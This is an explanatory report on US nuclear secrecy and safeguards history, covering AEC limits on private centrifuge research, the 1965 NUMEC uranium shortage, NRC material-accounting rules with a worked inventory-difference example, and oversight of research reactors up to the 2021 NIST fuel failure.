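The AEC also had a commercial interest, since it sold nearly all the enriched uranium used outside the communist countries. In 1960 Arthur Hartman, a State Department official, had expected German companies to suspect that Washington wanted secrecy to protect that monopoly. McCone had suggested selling American reactor fuel so cheaply that nobody else would want to enter the business. He meant this to limit the spread of centrifuges, so the commercial and security motives are hard to separate.

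The companies had little to gain by refusing. They depended on the AEC for data and clearances, and they couldn't publish or freely sell what they found. They would also have needed an AEC licence to build a plant. By asking them to stop instead of ordering them to, the AEC avoided having to prove in court that it had the power to give such an order to a private laboratory.

The Atomic Energy Commission had used the same approach in March 1950, when it asked *Scientific American* to cut parts of physicist Hans Bethe's article on the hydrogen bomb. The magazine removed several sentences and destroyed 3,000 copies it had already printed.

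The government's power over private Restricted Data came to court in 1979, when *The Progressive*, a magazine, refused to withdraw an article on the hydrogen bomb. A federal district court issued a preliminary injunction against publication. After essentially the same information appeared elsewhere, the government dropped the case and the court lifted the injunction. The government had shown that it could get an order quickly, at least for bomb design, but no higher court decided whether the "born classified" rule was constitutional. A centrifuge company would also have argued a different case, because it wanted to build machines rather than publish.

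### "Reasonable potential"

Centrifuges and gaseous diffusion were already proven ways to enrich uranium. For other methods of separating isotopes, the government imposed secrecy at a later stage of research, under notices of December 1967 and August 1972. Researchers could work openly until they showed a "reasonable potential for the separation of practical quantities of special nuclear material", after which the work was classified. The Federation of American Scientists calls this an anomaly because such information becomes classified in its "adolescence" rather than being born classified.

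The rule let physicists discuss untested ideas with colleagues and publish their results, and the government didn't have to guard every method that might fail. But somebody had to decide when a method was promising enough to restrict, and the terms "reasonable" and "practical" set no measurable threshold.

An earlier case suggests how officials made that kind of judgement. Before 1960 the AEC had released some of its centrifuge research, but could classify the technology once it "could reasonably be used for the production of large quantities of U-235". In December 1959 C. L. Marshall, the AEC's director of classification, argued that new European work was reaching that point. In his memorandum, also in the National Security Archive's collection, he relied on a trend over about fourteen years, in which the machines' capacity to separate isotopes had risen more than tenfold and their cost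 had fallen more than tenfold. He also noted that a country short of electricity could run them. Marshall was making a forecast, because nobody in Europe had built a production plant.

Private researchers would usually be the first to know that a method was working, but they would have a reason to delay reporting it, since secrecy would cut them off from colleagues and investors. By the time they were certain, they might already have published the important steps. But if they reported too early, they might lose the freedom to work on a method that would never produce a useful amount of enriched uranium.

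The phrase "practical quantities" raised another difficulty, because a method can be too expensive for making reactor fuel but still good enough for making a weapon. British officials had warned in 1960 that someone who didn't care about the cost might use published centrifuge designs to produce highly enriched uranium.

For decades the government had no codified regulations on how to classify Restricted Data, until the Department of Energy issued the first in 1998. Under those rules, only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy could classify privately created information as Restricted Data, and had to do it personally and in writing. The rules gave private researchers a named person who had to take responsibility for the decision, though it still depended on a judgement about a method's potential. The Secretary first classified private information this way in June 2001, for a laser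 enrichment process called SILEX.

### The AEC lets companies back in

In June 1971 the AEC announced that it would again give companies access to enrichment technology. It expected nuclear power capacity to grow more than fortyfold by 1990, and its own plants, even after improvements, could meet demand for enriched uranium only until about 1981. A new diffusion plant would cost around $1 billion, plus about $700 million for the power supply. In March 1972 AEC chairman James Schlesinger told the Joint Committee that private industry should take responsibility for providing the new enrichment capacity.

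Competition from Europe was also growing. In August 1969 the Atomic Energy Commission (1969) had reported to the Joint Committee's chairman on a visit to examine a British centrifuge intended for a joint venture with West Germany and the Netherlands. The three governments agreed in spring 1970 to pool their research. By 1973 they had three pilot plants under construction, and the companies the AEC had kept out of the field risked losing the market to European ones.

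The AEC chose participants in two steps. Seven companies were still in the programme by August 1973: General Electric, Westinghouse, Exxon Nuclear, United Aircraft, Reynolds Metals, Electro-Nucleonics and the tyre maker Goodyear. They could see classified data on diffusion and centrifuges and do their own research on either. The AEC wanted them to eventually invest in enrichment plants or in factories that made the equipment.

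The Atomic Energy Commission published amended permit rules on 2 May 1973. An applicant had to need the data for its business, be potentially capable of helping to build and run large industrial facilities, and show reasonable assurance of enough resources. Companies under foreign ownership or control were ineligible. There were two classes of permit, one for companies deciding whether to enter the field and one for companies that already had, or were proposing, a substantial project.

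The permit holder also had to let the government use its enrichment patents and technical data for reasonable royalties, and had to offer other companies, including foreign ones, the same terms if the AEC asked. These requirements applied even if the permit holder didn't want any of the AEC's data. That makes sense if the purpose was to cover the company's own discoveries too, since these would also be Restricted Data. The AEC was now allowing private research under conditions, after several years of asking companies not to do it.

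Abajian and Fishman, whose own company was in the programme, complained that the government had opened the field without giving investors enough information to enter it. According to published estimates, enrichment cost about 30 to 40 dollars per separative work unit (SWU) with centrifuges and about 40 to 43 dollars with diffusion. An SWU is the standard measure of how much enriching a plant does. But the AEC had not declassified the detailed costs, so a bank or power company could not check the estimates. Investors also worried that the AEC would keep competing with them from its old plants, which were cheaper to run, and that antitrust reviews would delay a licence. By August 1973 no company had agreed to build a plant.

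### Whether the stop worked

The AEC stopped the four companies' research, but it is much less clear that this prevented a private enrichment plant. No such plant appeared immediately after the AEC reopened the field, even though the government was by then asking for one, and the companies might have given up for financial reasons anyway.

Development also continued in the United States. The AEC moved the research entirely under its own direction and carried on with contractors, including Union Carbide and the Garrett Corporation. By 1973 some of its early machines had been running continuously for more than eight years, so they must have been running before or during the period when the private work stopped.

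The main purpose was presumably to slow the technology's spread to other countries. In a 1964 study, Union Carbide, an AEC contractor, estimated that a highly industrial country such as Sweden would need eight years to build a small centrifuge plant for weapons, or five if it had some technical knowledge of the American work. For a country such as Brazil, that knowledge would cut the time from about nine years to about seven. The firm's estimates implied that secrecy could delay a country by two or three years. But these were rough guesses, and in 1960 the firm had estimated five years for highly industrial countries without assuming such knowledge. The 1967 task force also accepted that a country might make "significant progress" using unclassified information alone.

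The AEC had a diplomatic reason to keep the companies' centrifuge work secret. West German officials said they could not legally classify their own work if the British or Dutch left theirs open, so each country's secrecy depended partly on the others'. If American companies had published their designs, the agreement might have collapsed. But the AEC could keep the work secret without stopping it. It had let cleared companies work in secret in the early 1960s and did so again in the 1970s. Stopping the research did reduce the risk of a leak, because fewer people would know how to build the machines.

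The most damaging leak came from Europe. In the mid-1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, stole centrifuge designs from the enrichment plant at Almelo in the Netherlands. Pakistan used them, along with equipment bought through secret purchasing networks, to make weapon-grade uranium, and Khan's organisation later supplied Iran and North Korea. The four American companies' compliance could not have prevented this. The Dutch had put their work under government secrecy, as the United States had asked, but they later built the plant where Khan got the designs.

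Stopping private centrifuge research probably delayed American industry, though not decisively. The three European pilot plants were due to have a combined capacity of about 90,000 SWU a year by autumn 1974, roughly 0.5 per cent of the capacity of the AEC's diffusion plants. The AEC was also building a centrifuge test plant that would be appreciably larger than the first Dutch one. But American companies were only beginning to work out whether they could profit from a technology that some of them had wanted to develop in 1960.

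## Accounting for nuclear material, from the missing uranium of 1965 to present rules

While the AEC was trying to keep centrifuge designs secret, it was already supplying private companies with highly enriched uranium, which contains at least 20 per cent uranium-235. The companies made it into fuel for naval reactors and an experimental nuclear rocket. Under its 1955 policy, the AEC mostly trusted the companies to safeguard the uranium because they had to pay for whatever they lost. In 1965 the AEC found that a large amount of uranium was missing from a plant in Apollo, Pennsylvania.

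### The shortage at Apollo

The plant belonged to the Nuclear Materials and Equipment Corporation (NUMEC), which the chemist Zalman Shapiro had founded in 1957. Its workers turned uranium hexafluoride into oxides and carbides for reactor fuel, and recovered uranium from scrap. Every such plant loses some uranium in air filters, waste water, chimney gases and the dust on people's shoes.

AEC inspectors had worried about NUMEC's records for years. *Report to the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy* (1967), by Congress's auditors at the General Accounting Office, describes their inspections. In September 1960 the AEC found that the plant did not have adequate control of its material. In 1962 it found that NUMEC couldn't tell which part of the plant was losing uranium, and hadn't counted any of its stock between March 1961 and May 1962. In February 1964 inspectors found more uranium than NUMEC was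 accountable for under some contracts, which meant the company didn't know how much it had. Each time the AEC made suggestions and NUMEC promised to improve.

The shortage emerged as NUMEC closed out a contract with Westinghouse for the rocket programme. The government had supplied about 1,013 kilograms of uranium-235, and about 713 had gone out as finished product. NUMEC had to return the other 300 or pay for them. An AEC inventory in September 1964 had already shown a large gap, but NUMEC was still processing material. The AEC put off the rest of the survey, partly to let a new accounting manager settle in, and then cancelled it. In April and May 1965 the AEC counted again and found 53 kilograms of uranium-235 missing, worth about $735,000.

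NUMEC rejected the result because the AEC had not counted the uranium in some 700 used air filters. The company also dug up two pits where it had buried waste and recovered about 7 kilograms.

That November the Atomic Energy Commission sent a larger team to account for all the uranium the plant had handled since it opened. According to the team's April 1966 report, *Control Over Enriched Uranium*, NUMEC had received 14,693 kilograms of uranium-235, shipped 13,993 and still had 522, which left 178 missing. To check the stock, the team listed about 2,300 items and weighed a random sample of 146. Six weights were wrong for no obvious reason, within the sampling plan's limit of twelve. The team also counted the gamma rays from uranium-235 in the filters and estimated that the filters held about 6.5 kilograms of it.

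It then tried to explain the 178 kilograms. From NUMEC's records, the team estimated that 58 kilograms had left in liquid waste and 16 through the chimneys. Nobody had measured what left on shoes and laundry, so the team allowed 5 kilograms, based on another plant's experience. With some smaller items, the total came to 84.2 kilograms. The other 93.8 kilograms, 0.64 per cent of everything the plant had received, was recorded as "material unaccounted for". The New Zealand Press Association's *Enough For Six Bombs*, a newspaper report from that September, rounded this figure to 100 kilograms.

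### What remains disputed

The AEC's team found no evidence of theft but could not rule it out. The auditors reached the same conclusion in 1967. The records were too poor for them to tell when or where in the plant the uranium had disappeared. NUMEC paid for the missing uranium and blamed processing losses.

Some American officials came to believe that the missing uranium had gone to Israel's nuclear weapons programme. Mattson sets out the evidence in *The NUMEC Affair*, an introduction to declassified files on the case. The CIA reportedly found traces of uranium enriched to 97.7 per cent near Israel's nuclear complex at Dimona. Only the AEC's plant at Portsmouth, Ohio, made uranium of that enrichment, and NUMEC processed it for naval fuel. In 1980 a former employee told the FBI that one night in early 1965 he had seen armed strangers at Apollo loading canisters onto a truck, with papers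 for a ship to Israel.

The CIA hasn't released the reports behind the Dimona finding. Glenn Seaborg, the AEC's former chairman, wrote the only declassified document in the collection that attests to it. The employee spoke fifteen years after the event, and the plant's later owner had fired him. Mattson himself calls the evidence strong but "not incontrovertible". The FBI investigated Shapiro, but the Justice Department never prosecuted him, and he died in 2016.

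The government's own reviews did not settle what happened to the missing uranium. The Federation of American Scientists' *GAO Report on the 1965 NUMEC Affair Declassified* (2010) says that a secret 1978 review by government auditors only highlighted the mystery. Thomas, a local reporter, suggested in *Nuclear material doled out ‘like it was candy’ 50 years ago* (2017) that digging up the company's old waste dump might be the only way to find out.

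The plant's total losses rose to about 260 kilograms by the end of 1966, which NUMEC again attributed to processing. After the plant was dismantled, more than 330 kilograms were unaccounted for. Other companies also lost large amounts. The History News Network's *Did Israel steal uranium from a town in Pennsylvania in the 1960s?* reports that 20 American commercial sites apparently lost 995 kilograms of uranium between 1952 and 1968. If ordinary processing lost that much, a shortage is weak evidence of theft, but processing losses could also have concealed a large theft.

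AEC staff knew this, and in February 1966 they told the commissioners that the accounting system relied on a "presumption of honesty and financial responsibility" and might not reveal deliberate, systematic diversion. Lewis Strauss had raised much the same doubt in 1955, when the AEC chose the looser rules.

### The advisory panel of 1967

In July 1966 the AEC appointed a panel of seven to review how it safeguarded special nuclear material. Ralph Lumb, who ran a nuclear research centre in Buffalo, chaired the panel, and its members included a retired partner of the accounting firm Price Waterhouse. The panel's March 1967 report is an appendix to the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *AEC Omnibus Legislation 1969* (1969), the record of a hearing on penalties.

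The panel believed there was no evidence that anyone had diverted material from domestic programmes to unauthorised use. But it thought the AEC should stop relying on the material's high price to protect it, because that price would encourage theft if a black market developed.

Several of the panel's thirteen recommendations dealt with theft. Someone who sold the material purely for money faced at most five years in prison and a $10,000 fine, although the material might be worth millions. The panel wanted heavier sentences, rewards for informants, and background checks on anyone with access to more than 5 kilograms. It also wanted minimum standards for guards, locks and fences, because licensees had no specific standards to meet.

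It wanted the AEC to set a limit on unexplained losses for each kind of operation, and to require an investigation whenever a company exceeded it. It also wanted the AEC to review the design of new plants, because the design affects how well people can measure and guard the material. Companies had kept some scrap for as long as ten years without measuring it properly, so a thief could take good material and hide the loss by overstating how much uranium the scrap contained.

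The panel wanted the AEC to put most of its effort into the largest and most accessible stocks. It would have exempted sites with less than 350 grams from special safeguards, because a thief would need too many accomplices to collect a dangerous amount from them.

The AEC had already started to change its rules. From February 1967, licensees allowed to hold more than 5 kilograms had to keep written accounting procedures and count their stock at least once a year, and most had to send the AEC a description of their controls. The General Accounting Office still called the AEC's use of its powers at NUMEC "less than clearly effective". It thought the AEC should have done more than encourage the company, for example by stationing an inspector at the plant.

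### How the accounts work

The present rules are in Part 74 of the NRC's regulations, and the eCFR's *Material Control and Accounting of Special Nuclear Material* gives their text as of June 2026. A company that wants to process more than small amounts of this material must submit an accounting plan with its licence application, and the NRC must approve the plan. The people who keep the accounts must be independent of the people who run production.

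The company first divides the plant into material balance areas, parts for which staff can measure everything that enters and leaves. They record each transfer between areas so that, unlike NUMEC, they know roughly where to look if material goes missing.

When a shipment arrives, staff weigh it and take samples, and a laboratory measures how much uranium it contains and how much of that is uranium-235. The staff compare the results with the sender's and must resolve any significant difference. Both companies also report each transfer of a gram or more to a national database, the Nuclear Materials Management and Safeguards System. The sender must report by the end of the next working day and the receiver within ten days. The receiver therefore can't hide a delivery by leaving it out of its books unless the sender colludes.

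Once staff have measured the material in a container, they can seal it. A seal won't stop a determined thief, but while it is unbroken, staff can rely on the earlier measurement without opening the container again.

At set intervals the company takes a physical inventory. Staff stop transfers at an agreed moment and clean out equipment where they need to. They make sure that they count every item and count none twice, and measure anything that has no reliable measurement. They then calculate:

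inventory difference = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

The first three terms give the amount that should be there according to the books, and the closing stock is what staff found. A positive result means that material seems to be missing. If the result is negative, as at NUMEC in 1964, staff found more material than the books can account for, which is a sign that the measurements may be wrong.

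The company then corrects its books to match the count, reports the result to the NRC and the database, and investigates if the difference is too large. Each period therefore starts with books that match the count, and an old loss shows up only in the record of past differences.

### A worked balance

Suppose a plant that processes highly enriched uranium begins a six-month period with 2,000 kilograms of uranium-235. It receives 1,500 kilograms and ships 1,480. At the end of the period, staff find 2,017 kilograms. The inventory difference is 2,000 + 1,500 − 1,480 − 2,017 = 3 kilograms.

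Every weight and laboratory result has a small error, so some inventory difference is normal. The standard error of the inventory difference is the typical size of the difference that measurement errors alone would produce. Suppose it is 2 kilograms here. A plant of this kind must investigate a difference that exceeds both three times the standard error and 300 grams of uranium-235. Three times the standard error is 6 kilograms, so the plant does not have to investigate a difference of 3 kilograms.

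But the 3 kilograms may really be gone. If the errors follow a normal distribution, a plant that had lost nothing would show a gap of 3 kilograms or more in about one inventory in fifteen, and the alarm would go off just as rarely at a plant that had lost 3 kilograms. A thief would have to take 6 kilograms for the chance of an alarm to reach 50 per cent, and about 8.6 kilograms for it to reach 90 per cent.

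The NRC could lower the threshold to twice the standard error, or 4 kilograms. The alarm would then detect a loss of 3 kilograms about three times in ten. But a plant with no material missing would have a false alarm about once in 44 inventories, compared with once in 740 now, and might have to count everything again each time.

More accurate measurements would make losses easier to detect without causing more false alarms. For this kind of plant, Part 74 therefore limits the standard error to 0.1 per cent of the "active inventory", which is the sum of the opening stock, additions, removals and closing stock, leaving out any material that appears twice based on the same measurement. In the example, the active inventory is at most 6,997 kilograms, so the standard error can be at most about 7 kilograms.

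A thief might take 3 kilograms every six months, which would add up to 12 kilograms after four periods. Random errors partly cancel out, so if they were independent, the standard error of the total would only have doubled, from 2 to 4 kilograms, and the loss would be three times the standard error. Plants must therefore compare a suspicious result with their earlier ones. A scale that always reads slightly wrong can produce the same steady pattern, so staff must keep testing their instruments against known standards and stop using one for the accounts if it strays too far.

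### Three categories of material

How much accounting a company has to do depends on how much material it holds and how useful that material would be for a weapon. Part 74 has three categories, and the top one is a "formula quantity", which means at least 5 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, 2 kilograms of plutonium, or an equivalent mixture.

| | Low strategic significance | Moderate strategic significance | Formula quantity |
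|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium-235, enriched to 20 per cent or more | More than 15 g, up to 1 kg | More than 1 kg, less than 5 kg | 5 kg or more |
| Plutonium | More than 15 g, up to 500 g | More than 500 g, less than 2 kg | 2 kg or more |
| Uranium-235, enriched to at least 10 but less than 20 per cent | More than 1 kg, less than 10 kg | 10 kg or more | Does not apply |
| Uranium-235, enriched to less than 10 per cent | 10 kg or more | Does not apply | Does not apply |
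| Longest time between inventories | 12 months | 9 months | 6 months |
| Limit on the standard error | 4.5 kg of uranium-235 or 0.125 per cent of active inventory, whichever is greater | 0.125 per cent of active inventory | 0.1 per cent of active inventory |
| Longest time between independent reviews of the system | 24 months | 18 months | 12 months |

Ordinary power-reactor fuel stays in the lowest category, however much of it a company has, because nobody can make a bomb from it without enriching it further. About 250 kilograms of uranium enriched to 4 per cent contains ten kilograms of uranium-235.

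In the two higher categories, the accounts must be good enough to detect falsified records, whether by one employee or two working together. Plants with formula quantities must also test each stage of the process between inventories, with at least a 95 per cent chance of detecting a sudden loss of 5 kilograms. The test must detect the loss within three working days if the material is ready for use in a bomb and easy to carry off, and within a week otherwise. If it indicates a loss of more than 5 kilograms, the plant must normally stop the affected work until it has investigated.

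Some duties apply to almost all licensees. A licensee with one gram or more must let NRC inspectors see the material and records, and must tell the NRC within an hour of discovering a theft, attempted theft or other loss (excluding ordinary inventory differences). At plants with fresh material in formula quantities, nobody may warn the staff that a safeguards inspector has arrived unless the inspector asks them to.

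Reactors are exempt from the detailed rules in the table. Their fuel comes in separate, identifiable pieces, and the 1967 panel thought irradiated fuel much less likely to be diverted than powders or solutions. But a reactor owner licensed to hold more than 350 grams, the figure the panel had suggested, must do a physical inventory every year.

The NRC is now rewriting many of its regulations. Nuclear News' *NRC to make sweeping changes to fuel cycle regs* (2026) lists Parts 30, 37, 40, 70 and 72 as those the fuel-plant proposals would amend, but not Part 74. A separate proposal for very small reactors would affect Part 74, according to the Health Physics Society's *NRC Proposed Rules* (2026).

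### Enrichment plants and undeclared production

An enrichment plant could help to make a bomb while its accounts still balanced. The operator could bring in natural uranium, enrich it and take it away without recording any of it. Or the operator could enrich recorded uranium further until it was suitable for weapons. Enrichment moves uranium-235 from one batch to another without creating or destroying any, so the inventory difference would stay close to zero as long as all the recorded uranium remained on the site.

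Section 74.33, which the NRC added in 1991, therefore makes these plants look for production as well as losses. Their accounts must include natural and depleted uranium, which the ordinary rules leave out. The section covers plants licensed to make low-enriched uranium for reactors, and each must have a detection programme that is independent of its production staff. The programme must give "high assurance" of detecting:

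- any uranium enriched to 20 per cent or more;
- uranium enriched to 10 per cent or more, if the plant could make enough within 370 days to reach the moderate category;
- any unauthorised production of low-enriched uranium.

An enrichment plant can't easily stop all its machines for a count, so staff estimate the uranium inside the running equipment every 65 days. At least once every 370 days, they combine this estimate with a full count of the uranium outside the equipment to get a balance for the whole plant. Twice the standard error of that balance must be less than 5 kilograms of uranium-235 or 0.25 per cent of the active inventory, whichever is greater.

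If staff discover unauthorised production, the company has one hour to tell the NRC. The rules make an exception for the first 24 hours after a centrifuge cascade starts up, when it may briefly exceed its permitted enrichment. An NRC guide also asks companies to plan how they will prevent as well as detect such production.

The company must put its approved accounting plan into effect before it has received a total of 5 kilograms of uranium-235, or before the NRC licenses it to test or operate the plant, whichever comes first. Natural uranium is only 0.7 per cent uranium-235, so the company would reach 5 kilograms after receiving about 700 kilograms of natural uranium. That is a tiny amount for a commercial plant, so the NRC can check the system before the company has much to enrich.

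### Measurement error and a weapon's worth

Critics of material accountancy have long pointed out that in a large plant the measurement error can be bigger than the amount needed for a bomb. The 1966 newspaper report estimated that 100 kilograms would make six bombs, or about 17 kilograms each. If the plant in the worked example just met the legal limit, with a standard error of 7 kilograms, it wouldn't have to investigate a difference of less than 21 kilograms. A thief could take enough for a bomb and have a better than even chance of not triggering an investigation at the next inventory.

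If NUMEC's first eight years had been a single accounting period, the same 0.1 per cent limit would have allowed a standard error of about 29 kilograms and set the alarm threshold at about 88 kilograms. The 93.8 kilograms that the AEC could not explain would barely have exceeded it. Inventories every six months would have made each period's threshold much lower, but small thefts spread over several periods could still have gone undetected.

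The 1967 panel accepted the criticism. It wrote in the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's hearing record that significant quantities could disappear within the measurement uncertainties, and that accounting alone was "not sufficient". It proposed combining accounting with guards, locks, inspections and surveillance. A theft of 3 kilograms may not show up in the material balance, but the thief also has to get the material out of a guarded area without breaking a seal or leaving a gap in a list of numbered containers. Plants with formula quantities also test each stage of the process separately. Each test covers much less material than the whole-plant balance, so a loss is easier to detect.

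This works well against outsiders and employees, but much less well when the company itself is dishonest, because the company hires the guards, applies the seals and writes the records. Part 74 requires protection against two colluding employees, but no accounting system can make a firm's managers report their own theft. The government has to rely on its inspectors and on other companies' records to catch them. AEC inspectors were often in the NUMEC plant in late 1965 and saw nothing suspicious, but the uranium was already missing by then.

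### International inspections

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which is linked to the United Nations, inspects civilian nuclear plants in many countries to check that governments aren't diverting material to weapons. The 1967 panel wanted the major powers to accept IAEA inspections voluntarily, and the United States offered to do so. The State Department's *Safeguards and Non-Proliferation Implications of Proposal to Have Next Enrichment Plants Built* (1975) describes the offer as covering the whole American nuclear programme except activities of "direct national security significance". The department had not decided whether the offer would cover the private enrichment plants that President Ford then wanted, and proposed to decide when they were nearly finished.

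Part 75 of the NRC's regulations now carries out the US safeguards agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency. Companies subject to its reporting rules file their inventory and transfer reports under Part 75 instead of Part 74. They may also have to count their stock on a different schedule, compare shipments batch by batch and keep records longer.

For these plants, the agency adds a check by people who work for neither the company nor the US government. That could help guard against a dishonest company, because its managers would have to deceive another set of inspectors. The inspections are meant to show that countries without nuclear weapons have no weapons programme, but they can't serve that purpose in the United States. The agency also has limited means of dealing with a theft. The panel complained in 1967 that once the agency's inspectors had detected a diversion, they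 could not find out whether a government, a terrorist group or a black-market dealer was responsible.

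## Conditions and inspections at research reactors since 1975

Research reactors are exempt from most of the detailed accounting rules, but each reactor's licence sets dozens of limits on the machine and the people who run it. NRC inspectors check whether the owner keeps to these limits, though they may visit smaller reactors only once every two years.

The United States had 30 working research and test reactors in April 2024, according to the *Audit of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Safety Inspections* (2024) by the NRC's internal watchdog, the Office of the Inspector General. Most belong to universities. The reactors' heat output ranges from 10 watts to 20 megawatts.

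### One company's licence

The Dow Chemical Company has run a TRIGA reactor in Midland, Michigan, since 1967. TRIGAs are a common type of research reactor whose core sits at the bottom of a deep pool of water. The NRC's *Facility Operating License* for Dow's reactor is a few pages long, but it requires the company to follow another fifty pages of "technical specifications."

Dow may run the reactor at up to 300 kilowatts of heat, roughly a ten-thousandth of what a large power reactor produces. The company may hold up to 3,400 grams of uranium-235 in fuel enriched to less than 20 per cent. It may keep whatever plutonium the reactor makes but may not separate it from the fuel.

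The most important specification is the safety limit, which says that no fuel element may get hotter than 500 °C. Above that, gas pressure inside some of the elements could break the metal cladding that holds in the radioactive material. None of Dow's required instruments measures fuel temperature, so the specifications control it by limiting the reactor's power. If power goes above 300 kilowatts, the reactor must "scram", meaning all three control rods drop into the core within one second and stop the chain reaction. Dow calculated that fuel running at 300 kilowatts would stay below 350 °C even if the pool then lost its water, which leaves a margin of at least 150 degrees.

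Experiments have their own limits, because putting a sample into the core or taking it out can speed up the chain reaction. Engineers measure this effect in units called dollars. Most of the neutrons from a fission come out at once, but a few come out seconds later. Operators can control a reactor because the chain reaction depends on these late neutrons. At one dollar, the reaction no longer depends on them, and the power can multiply in a fraction of a second. The combined effect of all experiments in Dow's reactor may not exceed one dollar, and staff must fasten down any single experiment whose effect exceeds 75 cents. They may not irradiate explosives equivalent to more than 25 milligrams of TNT.

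Whenever the reactor is running, Dow must have a licensed operator in the control room and a second person in the building who can follow instructions. The supervisor must be able to get there in about half an hour. A committee of at least four people must approve each new kind of experiment and audit the reactor every year. Dow's management appoints the committee, and the Dow director responsible for the licence chairs it. Staff who run the reactor can make up no more than half of the voting members at a meeting.

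If Dow breaks one of these rules, it must telephone the NRC by the next working day. It can usually restart the reactor once its own supervisor and director agree. But if the fuel exceeds the safety limit, the reactor must stay off until the NRC authorises a restart. The NRC can then keep the reactor shut without proving that it is dangerous.

Other owners work under similar documents. GE Hitachi's reactor at Vallecitos, California, for example, has specifications based on the same industry standard and NRC guidance, according to the *Technical Specifications for the GEH Nuclear Test Reactor*.

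### What an owner can change without asking

A research reactor would be of little use if its owner needed permission for every new experiment or replacement part. Section 50.59 of the NRC's regulations therefore lets the owner change the reactor or its procedures, or run a test that the safety report doesn't describe, without prior approval. The owner must get a licence amendment first if the change would require different technical specifications or if it fails any of several safety criteria, for instance by making a new type of accident possible or by raising the likelihood of a known one more than minimally.

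The owner applies these tests itself. Dow has to describe its changes and summarize each safety evaluation in its annual report to the NRC, so the regulator may not learn of a change until months later.

This saves a lot of paperwork, but it depends on the owner recognising when a change matters. In July 2024 an inspector found that the University of Utah had used section 50.59 for a change that needed new technical specifications, according to a table of violations kept by TRTR, the research reactor operators' association. A more serious case involved Aerotest Operations of San Ramon, California, which used its reactor to make images with neutrons. Between 2000 and 2010 it began using fuel with different uranium content and cladding, and mixed the types in one core. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Special Inquiry into the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Oversight of Research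 and Test Reactors* (2023) found no licensee documents to support these changes, and no sign that NRC inspectors had looked into them.

### Taking away weapon-usable fuel

The government can also change the terms of a licence it has already granted. Many research reactors used to run on highly enriched uranium, which lets a small core produce a strong supply of neutrons but which a thief could use in a bomb. In August 1982 the NRC published a policy statement on reducing the use of this fuel. The NRC's *OMB Supporting Statement* for the rule that followed gives the risk of theft or diversion as a reason, and notes that the agency also licensed exports of the same material. The NRC also hoped that foreign reactors might follow the American example.

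Reactor owners didn't want to pay for converting to low-enriched fuel. Changing the fuel requires new safety calculations and perhaps new equipment, and a university gets little in return. The NRC agreed with the owners that the federal government should pay most or all of the cost. The NRC's final rule, *Limiting the Use of Highly Enriched Uranium in Domestically Licensed Research and Test Reactors* (1986), required new reactors to use low-enriched fuel. Existing reactors had to convert only if federal money and a suitable fuel accepted by the NRC were available.

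The rule, now section 50.64, sets out the steps for conversion, and FindLaw's *Limitations on the use of highly enriched uranium (HEU) in domestic non-power reactors* reproduces its text. The owner submits a proposal, and the NRC confirms whether funding is available and sets the schedule. The owner then submits a safety analysis. After reviewing it, the NRC issues an enforcement order that directs the conversion and makes any necessary changes to the licence. An owner could also ask to keep its old fuel for a "unique purpose", but had to justify this under criteria that the NRC sent to every affected licensee in July 1986 (*Criteria for Unique Purpose Exemption from Conversion from the Use of HEU Fuel*).

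Dow's reactor has 3,400 grams of uranium-235, which falls into the lowest of the three security categories because the uranium is enriched to less than 20 per cent. The same amount in highly enriched fuel would be in the middle category, and an inspector would have to check the security every two years instead of every three. This comparison leaves aside used fuel, which is often too radioactive to steal easily.

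Most American university reactors that once used highly enriched fuel have converted to low-enriched fuel. The exceptions are a few of the most powerful ones, including those at MIT and the University of Missouri, which kept using highly enriched fuel for decades after 1986 because no available low-enriched fuel worked well enough in their compact cores. The NRC could therefore tighten existing licences for security reasons alone, without any accident or violation, and the promise of money probably made owners much less inclined to fight the change. However, a risk serious enough to justify the rule could continue for as long as the money or the fuel was missing.

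### How the NRC inspects

How often the NRC inspects a research reactor depends mainly on the reactor's power. Under the NRC's *Research and Test Reactor Inspection Program* (2020), inspectors complete a full set of safety inspections every year at reactors of 2 megawatts or more, every two years at smaller ones, and every three years at reactors that have been shut down for a long time. Each interval can run 25 percent longer, so a small reactor may go two and a half years between full sets of inspections. Security inspections follow a separate schedule based on how much weapon-usable material is on the site.

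At a large reactor, inspectors make two one-week visits to work through eleven procedures on subjects such as operator training, experiments, fuel movements and radiation protection. Small reactors have one general procedure, the NRC's *Class II Research and Test Reactors*, and another for transporting radioactive material. The inspector checks, among other things, whether enough staff were on duty and whether the operating logs are in order. To check how the staff handle fuel, the inspector can watch them or read roughly half of the fuel-handling logs since the last visit.

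The manual says inspectors should prefer watching work to reading about it. It also tells them not to give the owner advice. This keeps the owner responsible for safety and stops inspectors from inventing requirements that aren't in the licence.

The NRC's response to a violation depends on how serious it is. *Non-Power Production and Utilization Facility Inspection Reports* distinguishes violations that the agency formally cites from non-cited and minor ones. For serious violations, the NRC can impose a fine or issue an order that changes the licence. Under the inspection manual, inspectors should not penalise owners for finding and fixing their own problems, because that would give owners a reason to hide them.

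For 2023, the NRC budgeted about $770,000 for the equivalent of four full-time staff, up from three the year before, to inspect the 24 reactors below 2 megawatts. That is about two months of one person's time per reactor, including preparation and reports. At nuclear power stations, the NRC has long had resident inspectors, usually at least two working full time at each site, who can walk into the control room on any day.

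Comparing Dow's reactor with a power station isn't quite fair, because the power station contains vastly more radioactive material, and per kilowatt Dow's reactor gets far more attention from inspectors. But a resident inspector at a power station can see how people work when nobody has prepared for a visit, while an inspector who comes for a few days every year or two depends largely on what the staff have written down.

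### The fuel failure at NIST

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, runs a 20-megawatt reactor in Gaithersburg, Maryland, under an NRC licence. About 3,000 researchers from more than 260 organisations use its neutrons each year. Every five or six weeks the staff shut the reactor down and replace or rearrange some of its 30 fuel elements, which takes about twelve hours. They have to latch each element into place so that the cooling water can't move it. Before 2021 they could not see the latches, so they judged whether an element was latched by the feel and position of long tools.

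On 4 January 2021, operators at NIST's reactor left one fuel element unlatched. Over the next month, the force of the cooling pumps starting and stopping pushed it out of position. When operators started the reactor on 3 February, the element didn't get enough water, and at about half power it partly melted. Radiation monitors in the exhaust stack shut the reactor down automatically. Six workers had radioactive contamination on their skin or clothing, but the dose to the public was less than 0.5 millirem, compared with an annual limit of 100. A month later, NIST told the NRC that the fuel had exceeded its safety limit of 450 °C.

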